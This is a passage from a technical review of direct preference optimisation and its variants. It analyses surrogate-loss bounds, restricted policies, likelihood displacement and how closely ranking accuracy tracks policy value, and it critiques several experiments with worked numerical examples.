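| Cubic hinge | 0.216 | 0.88 |
| Logistic ($\beta = 1$) | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Actual error rate | 0 | 0.30 |

With noisy labels, the cubic hinge has the worst bound and the logistic loss has the best. The model orders every pair correctly in all these cases, so the profile measures how loose the bound is, not how well the model ranks.

Mohri and Zhong also describe the profile as decaying to zero for large margins. At fixed capacity it does the opposite. For the cubic hinge with $K=2$, it rises from 0.216 at $\gamma=4$ to 0.74 at $\gamma=20$ and tends to 1. Their formula for the best margin with the logistic loss is

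$$\gamma^* \approx K + \frac1\beta\log\frac{\epsilon}{\beta K},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the estimation error. With $K=2$, $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ this is $-3.3$. Evaluating their bound directly shows that the best nonnegative margin is then zero. With $K=10$ the best margin is about 4 and lowers the bound from 0.014 to 0.003, if training leaves the same estimation error for every margin. On clean data, a model with large capacity may therefore have something to gain from a margin.

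### The experiments with SA-DPO

In the first of two controlled tests, Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on 100 synthetic pairs of nearly identical responses, using LoRA, a method that adapts a small number of added weights. Standard DPO ended with a loss of 0.170 and a lead of about 1.7 for the preferred response, compared with 0.003 and about 6.3 for SA-DPO. They say DPO stalled because it enforces a margin on synonyms, whereas SA-DPO relaxes it. But DPO has no margin to relax, since it is SA-DPO with $\tau = 0$. SA-DPO also separated the synonyms much further, which it was meant to prevent. Its loss and lead imply a margin of about 0.5, which strengthens the gradient by at most 65%, so the margin alone hardly explains the difference.

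The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons with a fixed margin of 1. After 550 steps, the final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. The profile predicts this order, but 99.7% accuracy on human choices suggests that the figures were measured on the training pairs. If so, they show that steeper losses fit the recorded labels faster, including any wrong ones.

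The larger experiments measured ranking accuracy on test pairs. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k. They chose SimPO's margin of 0.7 by a search on validation data and set $\tau$ to about 3.4 so that SA-DPO's margin also averaged 0.7. They split the test pairs into "distinct" and "ambiguous" at the median embedding distance; the hard subset is the most ambiguous fifth. The accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

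| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback, hard subset | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

The standard deviations are at most 0.6 points outside the hard subset, so SA-DPO's lead of about two points over DPO looks real. This supports the claim that a margin can help ranking in practice. The comparison with SimPO doesn't show that the margin should depend on distance, because SimPO also drops the reference model and divides by length. The right comparison would have been DPO with a uniform margin of 0.7.

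The 11-point gain on the hard subset is harder to interpret. If that subset is the most similar fifth of all test pairs, it makes up two fifths of the ambiguous half. Accuracy on the rest of the ambiguous half must then be 80.0% for DPO, 77.0% for SimPO and 75.7% for SA-DPO, which reverses the order of the methods. Either SA-DPO gained accuracy on the most similar pairs partly by losing it on moderately similar ones, or the subset is defined differently.

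For the Qwen model, Mohri and Zhong also report that the lead exceeded a target margin on 58.0% of test pairs for DPO, 63.0% for SimPO and 72.3% for SA-DPO. They treat this as an estimate of the leftover term in their bound. But training for a margin produces larger leads, and they don't say whether they used the same target for all three methods. If SA-DPO's target was lower for similar pairs, it was easier to exceed.

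In the final experiment, the automatic judge PairRM chose the better of the Qwen models' responses to each of 200 prompts. SA-DPO beat DPO 58.5% of the time. The standard error is 3.5 points, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. None of the experiments tests the negative theorem. Testing it would require a model that comes close to the lowest loss in its class and still misorders many pairs.

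### Policies that cannot represent the reward

Restricting the policy can do more damage in DPO than a small reach. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study restricted policies, whose scores $s_\pi$ can express only some rewards. They prove that DPO, like reward modelling, finds the best fit in average Kullback-Leibler divergence, but only among the expressible rewards. If the true reward is not one of them, the result depends on the pair frequencies even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

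The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$. Relative to C, DPO's score is $\beta\theta$ for A and $-\beta\theta$ for B, so the policy cannot score both above C, although both are better. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, training sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1, the difference between their true rewards. With $\beta = 1$, the policy then produces A 67% of the time and B, the best response, only 9%. Its average true reward is 1.85, below the reference model's 2.00. Reinforcement learning with the true reward and the same policy class would choose $\theta \approx -1$ and reach 2.42.

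The logistic loss does not cause this failure, because the pairwise 0-1 loss can favour the wrong direction too. Suppose that annotators compare A with C $w$ times as often as either other pair. The 0-1 loss favours the wrong direction when $w$ exceeds 2.65, because a policy with negative $\theta$ misorders the most common pair. DPO moves in the wrong direction when $w$ exceeds 3.65, and it then finds the most accurate ranking in the class but makes the policy worse. A better H-consistency bound wouldn't help, and a margin on the common pair would push the policy further in the wrong direction.

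Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the score of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. To keep them from accounting for all of it, a penalty discourages any component that would change the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the policy. In the example, the penalty forces the numbers added to A and B to be equal. The scores can then fit all three preferences exactly, which requires $\theta = -0.5/\beta$ whatever the pair frequencies. At $\beta = 1$ the average reward is 2.20, short of 2.42, because the method matches reinforcement learning only for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

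They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% for the base model, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO, 32.6% after DPOP (a DPO variant) and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions themselves raised accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did best in nearly all their tests of whether the model favours the better of two responses, though IPO beat it in one test with a smaller Llama model. AuxDPO's free numbers can also absorb the effect of wrong labels, so these gains don't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from rewards that the policy couldn't express.

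## From a correct ranking to a better policy

The guarantees so far concern how scores rank responses. But a language model samples its responses, so what users see depends on each response's probability. DPO's score is only the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A policy can therefore rank two responses correctly by this score and still produce the worse one more often, or become worse overall.

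### Ratio order and probability order

In the earlier example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected response 0.20, and the trained policy gives them 0.02 and 0.10. DPO's score difference is positive, but the policy still produces the rejected response five times as often as the preferred one.

Perfect training need not change this. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, start from the optimum that DPO and RLHF share when the Bradley-Terry model holds:

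$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\left(\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model produces the second of two responses 20 times as often as the first, but 70% of annotators prefer the first, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ still produces the second 8.6 times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces the first 239 times as often. The first response becomes more likely than the second only if more than 95% of annotators prefer it when $\beta = 1$, or more than 57% when $\beta = 0.1$. So a policy that gives the preferred response a lower probability may still be optimal, because the objective penalizes departures from the reference model.

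The training loss alone doesn't determine which response is more probable either. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy makes the preferred response at least as probable as the other if and only if DPO's loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is how much higher the other response's log-probability is under the reference model. Here $c = \log 20$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.554. If $c$ is 50, as it can be when the preferred response is much longer, the loss has to fall to 0.007.

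Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability. They measured it on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs for four chat models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. The models' accuracy was 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% when log-probabilities were divided by response length. By their formula, perfect training would have given median accuracies of 93% to 99% without the length adjustment and 73% to 98% with it.

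The low figures partly reflect length, because annotators tend to choose longer responses, which have lower probabilities. The ideal figures may be too high. The formula uses the true share of annotators who prefer each response, and Chen and colleagues set this share just below 1 where all the raters agreed, although a handful of agreeing raters is weak evidence for a share that high. With a share of 99% and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the reference odds by about $10^{20}$, enough to reverse almost any order.

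Chen and colleagues ran a training experiment that doesn't depend on that formula. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and followed 1,000 training pairs. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked in the wrong order. DPO had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

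### When both probabilities fall

A policy can lower DPO's loss while making the preferred response rarer. Suppose the two probabilities in the same example become 0.005 and 0.01. The odds are now 1:2, ten times those of the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.585, compared with 0.626 for the policy with probabilities 0.02 and 0.10. But the preferred response is half as likely as before training, and 19.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared.

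Whether this is harmful depends on the rewards of those other responses. Let the true reward be 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one. If the remaining responses have an average reward of 0.5 under all three models, the overall average reward rises by 0.055 for the policy that gives the pair probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10, and by 0.093 for the policy that gives them 0.005 and 0.01. If the remaining responses average $-1$ instead, the overall average falls by 0.08 for the first policy and 0.20 for the second. DPO's score difference has the right sign in all four cases.

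The preferred response in a pair should sometimes become less likely. If three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ lowers the probability of the middle response from 33% to 24%, even though that response is preferred to the one with reward 0. A fall in the preferred response's probability is a warning sign only if the lost probability moves to worse responses.

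Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" and called it catastrophic when the probability shifts to much less preferable responses. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

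Their explanation starts from the way a language model computes token probabilities. It takes the inner product of an internal vector $h$ with a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, and converts the results, called logits, into probabilities. If only $h$ changes, a gradient step moves it along $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the other, so the logit of $z$ changes in proportion to

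$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle.$$

In a toy example, the vectors are single numbers: 1 for "Yes", $-1$ for "No" and $-2$ for "Never". Training "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $-1-(-2) = 1$, towards "Yes". If the probabilities start at 10% for "Yes", 85% for "No" and 5% for "Never", a step of size 1 changes them to 46%, 53% and 1%. The probability of "No" has risen relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but both have become less likely and "Yes" has gained the probability they lost.

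For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two responses, and find that the pairs with the highest scores contribute most to displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

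### Displacement since 2024

Later work still finds displacement in ordinary DPO. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium was trained for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from $-247$ to $-308$, and that of the rejected ones from $-259$ to $-437$. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both log-probabilities falling in Pythia-410M, with probability concentrating on outputs that the model already rated as likely. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that displacement makes DPO unsuitable for reasoning tasks, where the model has to produce the correct answer, not just a better one. In its experiments, late training sharply lowered the scores of wrong answers but did little to raise those of correct ones.

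Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show why the loss permits this. They prove that one obtains the same DPO loss from an RLHF objective that penalises changes only on the responses in the data. Under that objective, a policy can move probability to any other response without penalty. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward among those others. Setting the derivative to zero for a response $y$ in the data gives

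$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \exp\!\Big(-1 - \frac{r_{\max} - r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If some response outside the data is at least as good as $y$, the right side is at most $1/e$, so $y$ loses at least 63% of its probability. The ordinary RLHF optimum achieves the same loss, so the result shows that the loss allows displacement, not that training must cause it.

Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the score $\beta\log w$, where $w$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability, with $\beta(\log w)/w$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method for four epochs on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the untrained model's. DPO's win rate against the untrained model was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. Of the preferred responses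 that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

A win rate of 51% also means SquaredPO hardly improved on the untrained model. Its score is highest at $w = e$ and falls beyond that, so a correct sign no longer guarantees that the ratios are in the correct order. For example, if the policy makes the preferred response 20 times as likely and the other twice as likely, the SquaredPO scores are $0.15\beta$ and $0.35\beta$, which is the wrong order.

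Adding a fine-tuning term is the simpler remedy, although this can undo calibration. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added one to a length-normalised DPO loss. The scores of preferred responses stayed between $-0.07$ and 0.05, while those of rejected responses fell to $-14.2$. The paper includes no run without the term, so its results don't show how much the term contributed to the stability of the preferred scores.

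### What a correct order guarantees

The theorem of Nishimori and colleagues that a rank-preserving reward leads to a better policy has a short proof, based on the ratio $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for a fixed prompt. The average of this ratio under the reference model is 1, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. The policy's average true reward is the reference model's average of $r\,w$, so the gain, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]$, is

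$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w-1)\,r\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r, w),$$

the covariance between the true reward and the ratio. For two independent draws $y$ and $y'$ from the reference model, the covariance is also half the average of $(r(y)-r(y'))(w(y)-w(y'))$. If the ratios follow the order of the rewards, this product is never negative. It is sometimes positive as long as the responses are not all equally good and the reference model can produce all of them. In RLHF the ratio is proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, so a reward that preserves the order produces ratios that do too.

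The proof shows that the ratio order is sufficient for improving on the reference model, and it doesn't use ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider the probability order more important in practice, because we sample from the policy and not from the ratio.

But the ratios must rank every pair of responses correctly, including pairs that annotators never saw. Displacement can break this condition even when every pair in the data is ranked correctly. A restricted policy may also be unable to meet it, as in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, where DPO lowered the average reward.

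The theorem also does not cover rankings that are only nearly right. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$. The reference model's average reward is 0.70, and the optimal policy for the true reward reaches 1.57. A learned reward that swaps the values of B and C orders two of the three pairs correctly, and the optimal policy for it still averages 1.57 in true reward. A learned reward that swaps the values of A and B also orders two pairs correctly, but the optimal policy for it averages 0.31, less than half the reference model's average.

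Finally, the theorem is about the exact minimiser of the risk, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. It gives no rate for the gain as the data grow.

### From surrogate excess to policy error

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, bounds how far a learned policy is from the best policy within a fixed divergence from the reference model. He keeps the assumption that preferences depend on the difference of two rewards, but replaces the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model with an unknown increasing function, the link. He learns the difference of log-ratios, which he calls the index. The index only needs to be correct up to a positive constant factor, because the divergence limit fixes the scale afterwards.

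The bound goes through the AUC. Take two comparisons, possibly for different prompts, one in which the second response won and one in which it lost. The AUC is the probability that the index is higher for the former, if the index measures the second response's lead. This uses more information than the pairwise 0-1 loss, which only checks whether each index is above zero. Kallus then combines three results:

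| Quantity | Order of the bound | At ε = 0.0001 | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess logistic risk | ε | 0.0001 | |
| Shortfall in AUC | √ε | 0.01 | a loss that penalises errors in the stated probability at least quadratically |
| Error in the index | ε^(1/4) | 0.1 | a policy class that contains the optimal policy, good coverage by the comparisons, a smooth link without flat parts |
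| Error in the policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.1 | a positive lower bound on the reference probabilities of possible responses |

These numbers leave out unknown constants. Reducing the last bound by a factor of ten requires a surrogate excess of $10^{-8}$. If the excess falls like $1/n$ with $n$ comparisons, that requires 10,000 times as many comparisons.

The step from AUC to index also assumes that the AUC is close to its maximum, and that an index which nearly determines the true one is nearly proportional to it. Without something like the second assumption, a policy could rank all comparisons almost perfectly and still have the wrong spacing between responses. The last step looks the most fragile for language models. In the GPT-2 experiment above, a preferred response with the average log-probability has a probability of about $10^{-107}$ before training, so any lower bound on the reference probabilities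 must be tiny, and the theorem gives no estimate of how large its constant then becomes.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the logistic loss allows a more direct argument. Suppose the true and predicted log-odds all lie between $-2$ and 2. The curvature of the inner logistic risk is then at least 0.105, so an error of $u$ in the log-odds adds at least $0.052\,u^2$ to the risk. An excess risk of 0.0001 therefore limits the root-mean-square error in the log-odds to 0.044. This bound is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with a known constant because the argument does not go through the AUC, which discards how far apart the indices are.

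If the Bradley-Terry model fails, the logistic risk of a score model can't reach its minimum over all functions, so neither $\varepsilon$ nor the chained bound goes to zero. Kallus found a corresponding effect in simulations, where the policies learned by DPO and by his AUC method with a logistic surrogate earned less reward as the true link moved away from the logistic function. A method that estimated the link during training was the most robust. In a small test with Qwen3-0.6B, DPO again got worse, but the methods that estimate the link were less stable.

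### Choosing a target for policy value

The pairwise 0-1 loss does not depend on how much better one response is, although its risk does to some extent when annotators are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, misordering two responses whose rewards differ by $d$ adds $\tanh(d/2)$ to the expected loss. This increase levels off quickly, from 0.99 at a difference of 5 to 1.00 at a difference of 50. Kallus points out that many rewards agree with the true one on the sign of every difference and still lead to different policies.

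The covariance identity suggests a better target, at least for policies close to the reference model. When $\beta$ is large, the ratio is approximately $1 + (\hat r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r])/\beta$ and the KL divergence is approximately $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)/(2\beta^2)$. Substituting both for a single prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\approx\; \mathrm{corr}(r,\hat r)\;\mathrm{SD}(r)\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

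with the correlation and standard deviations taken under the reference model. For a given KL divergence, what matters is the correlation between the learned and the true reward. In the example with rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0, it is 0.996 if the learned reward exchanges B and C and $-0.42$ if it exchanges A and B, while the share of correctly ordered pairs is the same. A loss that gets only the order right, such as the hinge or sigmoid loss, leaves the spacing of the scores, and with it the correlation, largely undetermined.

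When the policy moves farther from the reference model, how useful a learned reward is also depends on the training algorithm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual reinforcement-learning method for language models. In their simplest case, the logit of a response grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of 0. The mediocre response's logit then grows about 120 times as fast as the best response's, and they prove that training can stall near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. A learned reward that wrongly ranks the mediocre response near the bottom helps because it prevents this stall.

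In their analysis, errors on responses that the policy almost never produces have little effect, at least for a limited training time. They therefore adjusted ranking accuracy to reflect how harmful each error is. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the adjusted measures usually predicted RLHF results better than plain ranking accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple class of policies.

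Better targets require information about how much better one response is than another, and comparisons provide little of this information when one response nearly always wins. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses ratings alongside comparisons. Its bound on the mean squared error of reward differences learned from comparisons contains the factor $R_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards. Raising $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 3 multiplies this factor by about 27,000. Although this is only an upper bound on the error, it suggests that developers who care about large differences in quality should ask annotators for ratings as well as choices.
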